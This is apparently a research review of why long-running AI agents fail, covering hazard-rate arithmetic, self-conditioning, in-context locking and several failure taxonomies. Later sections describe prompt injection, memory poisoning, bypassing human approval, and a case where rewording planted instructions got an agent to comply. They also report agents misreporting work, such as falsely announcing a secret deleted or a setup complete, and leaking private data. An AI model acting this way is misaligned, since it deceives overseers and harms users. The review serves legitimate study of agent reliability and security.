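GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets by the end of 2025, and Tekofsky found that late-2025 agents generally stayed on task for longer. But they often became less effective once they had done the most obvious work.

Recent business simulations show a similar change. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models from 2026 manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, although four of the five models did worse on average than a simple set of rules. The paper describes four kinds of failure, such as buying stock that nobody wants and paying for needless visits to machines, but none in which an agent quits.

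One of their cases resembles the start of the FBI episode. Kimi K3 tried to send stock to seven sites, but the system rejected all 49 requests because the warehouse didn't have enough of the products. The agent ended the day and waited for the next delivery. The simulations and scaffolds differ, so we can't credit the newer model alone for the different outcome. The team also chose its cases as illustrations, and 15 runs could easily miss a rare breakdown.

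In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents run a software company for 500 simulated days and try to finish with as much cash as possible. Some became passive. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.7 turned early to cutting costs and waiting, and finished with about $71,000 of its original $1 million. GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to nothing by day 420 and finished with $11.3 million. Because only the final cash counted, Sol's loss of customers was at least compatible with its goal, even though both agents might look as if they had given up on the business.

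The CEO-Bench results give little evidence that long runs cause this passivity. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less money than it started with. The scaffold also mattered a great deal, as the same models took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less in scaffolds built for programming.

Developers of long-running models now also worry about the opposite failure, in which an agent keeps pursuing a task against its instructions. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction.

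### Four failures under one name

All four kinds of goal abandonment occur in fairly short runs. Web agents forget their objective within a single task, trading agents yield to persuasion or stick to old habits within 30 steps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed its business by message 245. The spreadsheet habit has not been reported in short runs, but nobody seems to have looked for it there.

The evidence that length matters is stronger for goal abandonment than for identity confusion or invented narratives. Both trading studies found more drift after longer histories, even when agents had the same number of steps in which to fail. The experiment with the repeated token suggests that the content of the history matters more than its length. Neither trading study shows whether the hazard rate (the risk of failure at each step) also rises in open-world runs.

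The kinds of goal abandonment can be distinguished quite well by which remedies work. A more emphatic prompt removed most of the drift caused by persuasion, but did not stop agents from drifting after a detour. Repeated reminders did not help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had kept track of its instructions but treated them as no longer applicable; it needed the information that its stock had arrived.

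A test by Menon and colleagues provides evidence against the usual description of goal abandonment as weak instruction following. If that description were right, the models that follow instructions best should drift least. The test put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message directly after it. The two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run and also resisted drift. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often but inherited drift easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly obeyed the user, yet they resisted drift better than Qwen in several settings. The test covers only a few models, and it measures whom a model obeys when instructions conflict, which is just one part of instruction following.

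Pattern-matching predicts the results better. If it is the cause, an agent should be most at risk when its history contains many examples of some other activity, a new model should be able to inherit the problem from an old one, and old investments should be harder to give up than new ones are to choose. The results are consistent with all three predictions. The weakness is a familiar one, since earlier work on chat models, which Arike and colleagues cite, had already found that many examples of a behavior in a prompt can change how a model responds.

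Goal abandonment mostly comes from several familiar weaknesses. Agents forget the goal because of long-context degradation or gaps in their notes, are persuaded out of it because of sycophancy, and usually give up because they believe something false about the task. When they drop the goal out of habit, the cause is probably pattern-matching, which is missing from the usual list of four weaknesses, as is persona drift. The view that these failures are distinctive is right that an agent's history can change what it does next. A test that starts from an empty context will therefore miss some failures that a test starting from a recorded history can find in ten steps.

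The spreadsheets remain the least certain case because no one has published a comparison of how fresh copies of o3 or GPT-5 behave with and without their old Village notes.

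## Whether run length only multiplies small errors

In the simplest version of the familiar-weakness reading, an agent has the same small chance of a run-ending error at every step, and longer runs fail more often only because they have more steps. If so, a developer could measure the error rate in a short test and calculate how often long runs will fail.

### The arithmetic of a constant hazard rate

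Let p be the chance of a run-ending error at each step, whatever has happened so far. The agent gets through one step with probability 1 − p, so it gets through n steps with probability

S(n) = (1 − p)^n

The half-life is the number of steps by which half of all runs have failed, which is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p).

| Chance of a run-ending error per step | Runs that survive 100 steps | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
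| 5% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step looks barely better in a short test, but on average it completes about ten times as many steps before its first error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to argue that short benchmarks can make AI progress look slower than it is.

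The model is easy to check without knowing p. If 60% of runs survive 50 steps, a constant hazard rate predicts that 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% survive 100 steps, because the second 50 steps are as risky as the first. A lower figure, such as 20%, would mean the hazard rate rose during the run, and a higher one, such as 50%, would mean it fell.

A steep drop in success on longer tasks is consistent with the model. Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from their review that failure "compounds non-linearly with task length", which the model also predicts, because (1 − p)^n is non-linear in n.

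### Why the measured rate can rise or fall

A falling hazard rate may only mean that the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure per step, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. On the first step, the measured hazard rate is the average of the two, 2.55%. After 50 steps, 92% of the runs on hard tasks have failed, so most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks and the measured rate is below 0.5%, even though the chance of failure per step never changed within any run.

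The formula also assumes that every error ends the run immediately. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) drops this assumption and uses three probabilities: q that the agent introduces an error, r that it recovers from one, and b that an uncorrected error makes the run fail. Suppose q is 3% and b is 5% at each step, and an error can't end the run on the step that introduces it. About 11% of runs then survive 100 steps if the agent never recovers, compared with about 77% if r is 50% at each step.

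Even with no recovery, the hazard rate in this example rises from zero to about 1% after ten steps and 2.5% after fifty, although q and b stay the same. The longer a run has lasted, the more likely it is to contain an error that hasn't yet caused a failure, like the false line about Brindlemoor Teas in the shop agent's notes. The hazard rate can therefore rise even if the model makes new mistakes no more often on day 30 than on day 1.

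### The half-life of an AI agent

The best-known attempt to fit such a curve uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR recorded how long people took on 170 tasks, mainly in software and machine learning, and ran agents on the same tasks. It then estimated each agent's 50% horizon, the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

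Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, and its 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times as long. METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that an agent fails the whole task if it fails any subtask, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. But he called the evidence merely suggestive and did not know whether the model would hold for other kinds of task.

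People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant failure rate implies a success rate of about 0.4%, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. Ord pointed out that this pattern could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

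In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard rate changes. At k = 1 the rate is constant, below 1 it falls, and above 1 it rises. Estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. At that value, the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles. For people, k was about 0.37.

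This would count heavily against the distinctive reading if it showed that agents become more reliable the longer they work. However, METR compared success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, without tracking when agents failed within each task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could therefore produce the same curve, a possibility Ord had raised in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

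### What repeated attempts add

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves of this kind can't rule out a hazard rate that rises within every task. This is true of both the Weibull curve and the similar log-logistic curve that METR uses, however precisely researchers measure them.

Zhao learns more from repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed at a one-hour task twice as to complete one comparable two-hour task, since either way it faces two hours of the same risk. If the hazard rate rises during a task, the agent is less likely to complete the two-hour task than to succeed twice at the one-hour task, because the second hour of the longer task is riskier than the first. Two one-hour successes are then as likely as one success on a task between one and two hours long. The comparison works even when tasks differ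 in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

For GPT-5, in the older of METR's two data releases, the equivalent single task was about 1.2 times as long, whereas a constant hazard rate would make it twice as long. The five strongest models in that release all showed a rising hazard rate, and the 95% intervals excluded a constant one. This result uses only attempts that started at different times, because attempts launched together might fail together from a shared technical fault, which would look like a rising hazard rate.

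The newer release gives weaker support. Three of the five strong models with enough data showed a rising rate. When Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times METR had measured rather than estimated, the result was inconclusive for all ten strong models. AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, though Zhao checked the proofs and results.

Even the firmer result has two possible explanations. Agents may become more likely to fail as they work through a task, or tasks that take people longer may be harder for agents than their length suggests. Zhao notes that METR's data can't separate these explanations, and that doing so would require observing the same task at several lengths.

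### Errors that make further errors likelier

Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a very simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of its common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number, even if the total was already wrong, so an early error doesn't by itself make later turns count as wrong.

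All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, the models were still less accurate than at the start, which is ordinary long-context degradation. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The history had the same number of turns in every condition, so the additional loss can't be due to length. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

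Larger models overcame only one of the two problems. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but did worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. This tendency resembles hallucination snowballing and the pattern-matching behind goal drift.

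Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text. Another possible reason they give is that the software removed the models' earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers.

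Removing older turns from the context also helped models that didn't reason. But this remedy suits a running total unusually well, because the latest total contains everything that matters. An agent managing a shop can't discard its history so easily.

Something similar may happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotated records of failed agent runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

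### Whether newer models still do it

Later work suggests that reasoning only partly solves the problem. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10% to 20%. The models' new errors were similar in structure to those in the failed attempts. Neither outside feedback nor a model's own successful check of its work eliminated the effect. In the running-total task, a model could safely ignore its old answers, which may be why reasoning worked so well there.

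*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports this in Claude Sonnet 4.6 too, even on problems where the model was confident at first. Its results also bear on whether short tests predict long runs. It measured how often each model solved each problem with and without earlier wrong answers in the context. The correlation between the two rates was 0.52 for Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, and the GPT-4.1 correlation was not statistically significant. A model's success on a problem in a clean context was therefore a poor guide to its success after a few mistakes.

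Agents also repeat failed actions. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined small models just after a tool call failed. The faulty call was never the model's most likely next action before the failure, but afterwards it was the most likely one in a large fraction of the test cases.

Evidence from complete agent runs is harder to interpret. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. But the final steps of a task may be harder than the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, that are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Its edits with GPT-4 eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. An edit is more likely to fail on a difficult file, and the next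 edit to that file will also be difficult.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models over 23,392 runs and concluded that reliability falls faster than the constant-hazard formula predicts. This is true of Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, implying about 33% on tasks four times as long, but managed only 22.2%. However, the averages across all ten models suggest that reliability falls more slowly than predicted. The models averaged 76.3% on short tasks, which implies about 34% on the long ones, but they achieved 50.5%. Differences between the models would raise the predicted average somewhat, but probably not to 50.5%.

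The paper also presents early failures as a sign that errors lead to more errors. One model, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. But an agent that fails on its first subtask has had little time to accumulate mistakes, so the longest tasks may just have been harder from the start.

### In-context locking

An agent can also get stuck without making an obvious error. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on three games with hidden rules to discover, such as how an alien species with three sets of genes inherits its traits. A standard run took more than 60 tool calls on average, and the longest setting took more than 400. The best model averaged 14.33 points, compared with 26.52 for human volunteers.

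Luo and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. In-context locking arises during the run, when an agent fixes on an early assumption or habit and stops adjusting. Foundational capability gaps, such as poor planning or unreliable tool use, are there from the start. In one example of locking, DeepSeek-V3 spent dozens of steps breeding blue organisms with white ones, getting similar offspring and writing almost the same note each time.

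Their statistical evidence for locking is the entropy of the model's output:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely and low when one is much likelier than the rest. GLM-4.5's median entropy fell during runs in all three games, then rose slightly near the end, when the model wrote its final answer.

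We would expect entropy to fall with locking, but also if the agent had correctly worked out some of the rules or wrote all its notes to the same template. A link between low entropy and later mistakes would be stronger evidence of locking. The entropy results also cover only one model.

The two causes are hard to separate in practice. Luo and colleagues list eight kinds of failure and attribute four to capability gaps, only one (repetitive looping) to locking alone, and three to both.

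They also tried to show that the main obstacle was the task's length rather than its difficulty. They varied the number of hidden rules in one game from one to five and gave GLM-4.5 unlimited attempts. Each rule was worth 20 points, and they reported the model's score as a percentage of the maximum. The results look different when the percentages are converted back into points.

| Hidden rules | Reported score | Points earned |
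|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 6.9 of 20 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 5.6 of 40 |
| 3 | 9.37% | 5.6 of 60 |
| 4 | 7.03% | 5.6 of 80 |
| 5 | 5.62% | 5.6 of 100 |

The agent earned almost the same number of points regardless of how many rules there were. Its percentage score fell mainly because the maximum score rose, and even with a single rule it earned only about a third of the available points. This looks at least as much like a lack of basic competence as a failure to keep going.

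Tests that gave the agent more steps are better evidence that a longer run can itself hurt performance. In the grid game, GLM-4.5's average score peaked at 125 steps and was lower at 150. In the genetics game, its average was highest with the smallest budget, 25 steps. Luo and colleagues report better results when they cleared the history as it approached the context limit and had the agent reread its own notes.

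### From thirty steps to hundreds of thousands

The controlled experiments make it unlikely that errors in a long run are independent events with a fixed probability. Self-conditioning is better described as a known weakness in which each error makes more errors likely than as a new cause that only long runs produce, because researchers can trigger it in one call by giving a model a history with mistakes in it. Supporters of the familiar-weakness reading can accept this if they give up the idea that a test with a clean context measures the risk at step 500.

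All of these results come from bounded tasks, most of them short compared with open-world runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyzed 2,518 agent runs that it describes as long-horizon, which averaged between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro has taken more than 350,000 actions in the AI Village, at about 176 an hour. If each action had a 1% chance of causing an error that ended the run, the model would have had about a 3% chance of getting through its first two hours.

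Open-world runs last a long time because few failures end them. Claudius went back to selling snacks after the blazer episode, and Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually retracted its theory about an adversary. For such agents, the chance of recovering matters more than the chance of making a first mistake, and success curves from bounded tasks provide little information about recovery.

An agent's mistakes in the open world also change the world outside its context. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments on self-conditioning used artificial histories with no environment behind them. If the shop agent mistakenly orders 150 packets of tea from a real supplier, deleting the order from its notes might stop it from repeating the error, but the tea will still arrive and the agent won't know why.

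Self-conditioning could therefore be weaker or stronger in open-world runs than in the laboratory. In the Village, frequent new sessions clear most of an agent's recent mistakes from its context, but its notes can preserve false conclusions for months. The Village's transcripts might show which effect is larger. If errors become more frequent within each session and drop back at the start of the next, the context is the likely cause. If they increase from week to week, the notes are the more likely cause, though the changes of goal would make the weeks hard to compare.

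## How failure taxonomies draw the line between old and new

Deciding which agent failures deserve their own category often implies a judgment about whether they are new. Four groups published taxonomies of these failures in 2025 and 2026, and they draw the line between old and new in different places.

### Failures of social coherence

Shapira and colleagues make the strongest claim of novelty. They consider hallucination, bias and toxicity, inconsistent social reasoning, and refusal errors to be well-known weaknesses. They argue that their own cases go beyond this list because those failures emerge from the social setting in which an agent works.

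They call these cases failures of social coherence, meaning that an agent fails to keep a consistent picture of itself, other people and the conversation they are in. In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash asked it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email program and announced that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash also promised to reply "silently via email only" while posting in a public channel that the secret existed.

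Shapira and colleagues explain the failures by three things that current agents lack:

- A stakeholder model is a representation of whom the agent serves, whom its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully.
- A self-model would let an agent recognise the limits of its competence and resources. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete.
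- A private deliberation surface is somewhere to work things out unseen. The underlying models can reason out of view, but the agents still leaked information through the files they wrote and by posting in the wrong channel.

They also separate contingent failures, which better engineering could probably fix, from fundamental ones, which may require a different architecture. Their main example of a fundamental failure is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. A model receives its owner's instructions and the contents of an email as the same kind of tokens, so it can't reliably tell them apart. Some problems are both contingent and fundamental. For example, engineers can give an agent a private workspace, but the agent may still fail to recognize when other people can see into it.

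A failure can be fundamental without being new. Prompt injection, for example, also works on a chatbot that reads a web page. The endless background programs are a new symptom but probably contingent, since a time limit would stop them. *ClawSafety* (2026), a later study of attacks on similar agents, concludes from *Agents of Chaos* that some failures are built into the context window, so defences must go beyond filtering inputs. Such defences would be needed whether the failures were old or new.

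### What a search for agent-level failures can establish

Shapira and colleagues counted a flaw in the model only if it affected the safety or security of real users. They did not estimate failure rates and did not need to, since one clear case shows that a vulnerability exists. But to establish that a failure is new, they would need to show that the same model does not fail in this way without tools, memory and several people to answer to, and they did not run that comparison.

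The paper's discussion links some of the cases to the model. It cites earlier work showing that language models are poor at judging what to share with whom, and says the secret email case extends this finding to agents. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then answered the next person who wrote. The paper describes this as a failure that agents inherit from language models. Inconsistent social reasoning, one of the weaknesses on the paper's list, is also hard to distinguish from a failure of social coherence.

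For some cases, the missing comparison would be easy to run. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a stranger the Social Security number in its owner's email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis disclosed it unredacted, including the number, bank details and medical information. A researcher could paste the same email into an ordinary chat, tell the model who owns it, and make the same two requests. If the model made the same mistake, the cause would be a familiar model weakness, though the consequences are worse when an agent controls a real mailbox.

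The setup may also have caused some of the failures. The team acknowledges that it did not follow the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which are to avoid sharing an agent among several users and to keep untrusted people out of its channels. The cases are good evidence that known weaknesses can do more harm in an agent, and some may combine those weaknesses in new ways, but they do not establish a new cause of failure.

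### HORIZON and its seven categories

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made tasks longer in controlled steps and counted the failures. Its benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating-system commands, databases and simulated robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 1,995 of 3,132 runs.

One study defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions an ideal agent would need, so an agent's wasted actions don't make a task count as longer. It lengthens tasks by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. It then sorts the failures into seven categories and marks each as mainly specific to long tasks or as also present in short ones.

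| Category | What goes wrong | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The surroundings change, or the agent misses a change | Short and long tasks |
| Instruction | The instruction is unclear, or the agent misses part of it | Short and long tasks |
| False assumption | The agent treats an unchecked belief as fact | Short and long tasks |
| Planning error | The agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order | Short and long tasks |
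| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent stops applying an earlier constraint or piece of knowledge | Mainly long tasks |
| History error accumulation | Later steps build on an early mistake | Mainly long tasks |
| Memory limitation | Information the agent needs no longer fits in its memory | Mainly long tasks |

Even the categories specific to long tasks have familiar causes. In most of the paper's examples of catastrophic forgetting, the constraint is still in the context but the model fails to follow it, which is long-context degradation. In memory limitation, the model loses text that no longer fits in its context window or notes. History error accumulation resembles the false line in the tea shop's notes.

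Success rates fell in all four domains as tasks grew longer, dropping sharply after the first few extensions. For the robot arms, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as tasks lengthened, while Claude's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. If each level had only added another subtask with the same 93% chance of success, GPT-5-mini's rate would have fallen to just 86%, 79% and 74%.

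In the robot tasks, however, the model wrote its whole plan as a single output, which the simulator then carried out. These were not long runs, so the model had no growing history to mislead it and no notes to corrupt. The steep decline shows that longer plans are harder to write correctly, a weakness that can be found with a single prompt. The figures are also consistent with only nine tasks at each level, each run three times.

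### Whether the mix of failures changes with length

Wang and colleagues conclude that longer tasks change the kinds of failure that occur, with planning and memory failures becoming dominant. But they break down failures only by domain and by model, which doesn't show what happens when the same work takes longer. By domain, planning errors account for 95% of failures with the robot arms, 79% with databases, 75% on websites and 37% with operating-system commands.

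The design would make a comparison with short tasks difficult anyway. For websites and operating-system commands, the team started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time. This is a sensible way to ensure the basic tasks are feasible, but it leaves few short failures to compare with the long ones.

The planning errors that supposedly dominate long tasks belong to a category that the team also marks as present in short ones. They make up 51% of all failures when the appendix's figures are added up by domain, or 57% when added up by model. The three categories marked as occurring mainly in long tasks account for at most about 15%. History error accumulation appears only among the operating-system failures, at 0.1%, or about one run. The team names catastrophic forgetting as a dominant bottleneck in its conclusion, but by the appendix's figures it could account for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's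 failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

These shares are approximate because the paper reports them inconsistently. The main text attributes 27.5% of failures to memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumption combined, but the per-model figures in the appendix imply about 15%. One caption in the appendix also attributes the results to two older models.

At face value, the shares favor the familiar-weakness reading, since most failures in HORIZON are of kinds that also occur in short tasks. But some failures with familiar labels may also involve errors that accumulated over the run. Wang and colleagues labeled their worked examples by the nearest cause at the point where the run went wrong. If they labeled the full set the same way, an early planning mistake that ruined ten later steps would probably count as a planning error.

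### What annotator agreement measures

To check that the categories were usable, two experts independently labelled the same 40 failed runs. Wang and colleagues report their agreement as κ (kappa), a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. Its usual form is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of runs on which the two labels match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The experts reached 0.61. A language model then labelled the runs, and its agreement with one human on 40 of them was 0.84.

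If chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a κ of 0.61 means that the two experts chose the same label for about 31 of the 40 runs and disagreed on nearly a quarter. On the same assumption, a κ of 0.84 means that the model and the human chose the same label for about 36. The model agreed with the human more than the two experts agreed with each other, possibly because the team had calibrated it to that person's labelling.

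The 40 runs are 2% of the failures. If they were typical, about five involved memory limitation and probably none involved history error accumulation, so the agreement figures provide little evidence of how reliably anyone can identify the categories marked as mainly long.

High agreement between people applying the categories also would not show that the categories describe causes. Two people could agree perfectly on which of the shop agent's orders count as "ghost procurement" without knowing why the agent places them.

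### Seven incidents checked against the original report

Wang and colleagues also illustrate each category with an incident that they attribute to Agents of Chaos. A fit with an independent open-world study would be useful evidence for the categories, but two of the seven incidents match none of the 16 cases that Shapira and colleagues describe. In one, a cloud service renames folders while an agent is reorganising files. Wang and colleagues tell this story twice in a row, the second time as "a conceptual illustration". In the other, which is their only real-world example of catastrophic forgetting, after hundreds of turns an agent forgets a rule against answering outsiders.

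Three more incidents are based on real cases but differ from them in ways that affect the label:

- For instruction errors, they write that an agent refused to "share" some emails but agreed to "forward" the same ones, as if it had misread two words for one request. Jarvis actually refused to reveal one number and then complied with a request for the whole email, which is a different request.
- For history error accumulation, they write that an agent refused repeatedly before it gave in to emotional pressure. Ash in fact apologised and offered to remove the researcher's name straight away. Its firmest refusal, to delete its whole memory file, came later.
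- For memory limitation, they write that agents kept storing large attachments because they had no memory of what they had already stored. In the original, a researcher sent more than ten large emails until the mail server failed. The agents' memory files did keep growing, but only because she had asked them to remember every conversation.

The planning example is a conversation in which two agents relayed messages to each other, supposedly without end. The February version by Shapira and colleagues says it lasted at least nine days, but their revised version says it lasted about an hour, after which the agents stopped their own scheduled relays. Only the example of a false assumption, in which an attacker took the owner's display name, matches the original well. So none of the three categories marked as mainly long has a sound example from the open-world study.

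Even when a failure fits a familiar category, the category may explain little about it. Ash made a false assumption when it accepted the impostor as its owner, but so does everyone who falls for an impersonation. The label "false assumption" doesn't explain why Ash caught the impostor only in the channel where it could see their earlier conversation. That difference suggests the remedy Shapira and colleagues propose, which is to put the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's standing instructions.

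Wang and colleagues report that every failure they annotated fitted one of their seven categories, but these include labels as broad as "planning error" and "false assumption", which together could probably cover almost any failure.

### Microsoft's novel and existing failures

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents a scheme from the team that attacks the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. The scheme sorts failures into safety and security problems, and also into novel and existing ones. According to the *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*, the team applied failure mode and effects analysis, the kind of engineering method behind the US military standard, to both current systems and ones it expected to see.

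The team revised the scheme a year later, after testing deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) gives examples from both sides of the original line. The novel failures included the compromise and impersonation of agents. The existing failures, which the team thought agents would make worse, included three that matter here:

- In memory poisoning, an attacker plants instructions in an agent's lasting memory.
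- In cross-domain prompt injection, the instructions arrive in outside content such as a web page or an email.
- In a human-in-the-loop bypass, the agent gets around a step that requires a person's approval, for example because the person has become tired of approving requests.

The attacks that worked most reliably over the year exploited existing categories of failure. Microsoft's testers succeeded most consistently at bypassing human approval, and they often combined prompt injection with memory poisoning. This fits the view that agents mainly make known weaknesses more dangerous. However, Microsoft gives no counts, and testers may have tried the attacks they knew best. The company also writes that the year's findings proved some of its 2025 predictions wrong, but it doesn't list them in the announcement.

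The revision added seven categories, which are new in different senses. One covers poisoned plug-ins and tool descriptions that an agent takes from outside suppliers. Microsoft calls this novel because these attacks had no target until agents began to read tool descriptions written by third parties. The target is new, but the underlying fault is still that a model follows text it should not trust. Another covers an agent that gives a false identity to gain permissions from a second agent. Microsoft compares this with the confused deputy, an old problem in which an attacker tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority.

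A third addition, the disclosure of an agent's internal design, differs from the chatbot version mostly in severity. A chatbot that reveals its prompt usually just embarrasses the developer, but an agent that lists its tools helps an attacker plan the next step. All seven additions involve or help an attacker, so they don't obviously cover an agent that mistakes itself for a shopkeeper or spends weeks on spreadsheets without being encouraged to.

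### Failures among several agents

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems of several cooperating agents. They found 14 failure modes and grouped them into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an early version based on five software frameworks and 150 tasks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) summarises a later version based on more than 1,600 annotated runs across seven frameworks. The list seems to have been stable, since *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (October 2026) still gives 14 modes.

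MAST does not sort failures into old and new, but Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone will not fix all of them. They compare a group of agents to an organisation, which can fail badly even when its members are capable. This is in effect a claim about new combinations. In their tests, clearer roles and better coordination did not fix all the failures either. Anthropic's later experiment with groups of four agents supports part of the claim, since even the best groups did worse than a single agent with all the facts.

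Many of the 14 modes are familiar from single agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to its own agents' runs and classified 32.3% of the failures as misalignment between agents. Nearly two-thirds of those came from two modes that can also occur when an agent works alone: acting against its stated reasoning and straying from its task.

MAST at least has recognisable gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied it to three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. Two fitted well, but the third, in which the agents converged on a midpoint, had no clear match. The paper's closest match was mode 2.4, which it describes as agents holding different interpretations of the same target, but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists mode 2.4 as withholding information. Researchers who report the same code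 may therefore mean different failures.

Later work moves away from giving each failure one category. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because several causes can interact. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* describes methods that try to identify which agent and which step caused a failure. Some of these methods replay a run with one thing changed, which can test an explanation that a category would only record.

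### One incident under four schemes

In another case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher who did not own Ash suggested that they write a constitution for its Discord server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document. He added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in particular ways, such as by trying to get other agents to shut down. He also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed them from the server. When he asked Ash to act on the holidays, it refused about half the time, but he reworded the instructions until it complied. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

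HORIZON's examples do not include this incident, and neither Microsoft nor Cemri and colleagues classified it, so most of the labels below are inferences from the definitions.

| Scheme | Likely label | Old or new |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Fundamental failure to separate instructions from data | New, as an emergent failure of agents |
| HORIZON | False assumption, or history error accumulation | Also in short tasks, or mainly in long ones |
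| Microsoft | Prompt injection with memory poisoning, or goal hijacking | Existing, or a category added in 2026 |
| Cemri and colleagues | Straying from the task, as a loose fit | Not part of the scheme |

In HORIZON, the label for this incident depends on which moment counts as the failure. When Ash saved the link, it wrongly assumed that it could trust the document, so the label is false assumption. When it later removed people from the server, it was building on that mistake, so the label is history error accumulation. The incident can therefore fall on either side of HORIZON's line between short and long tasks.

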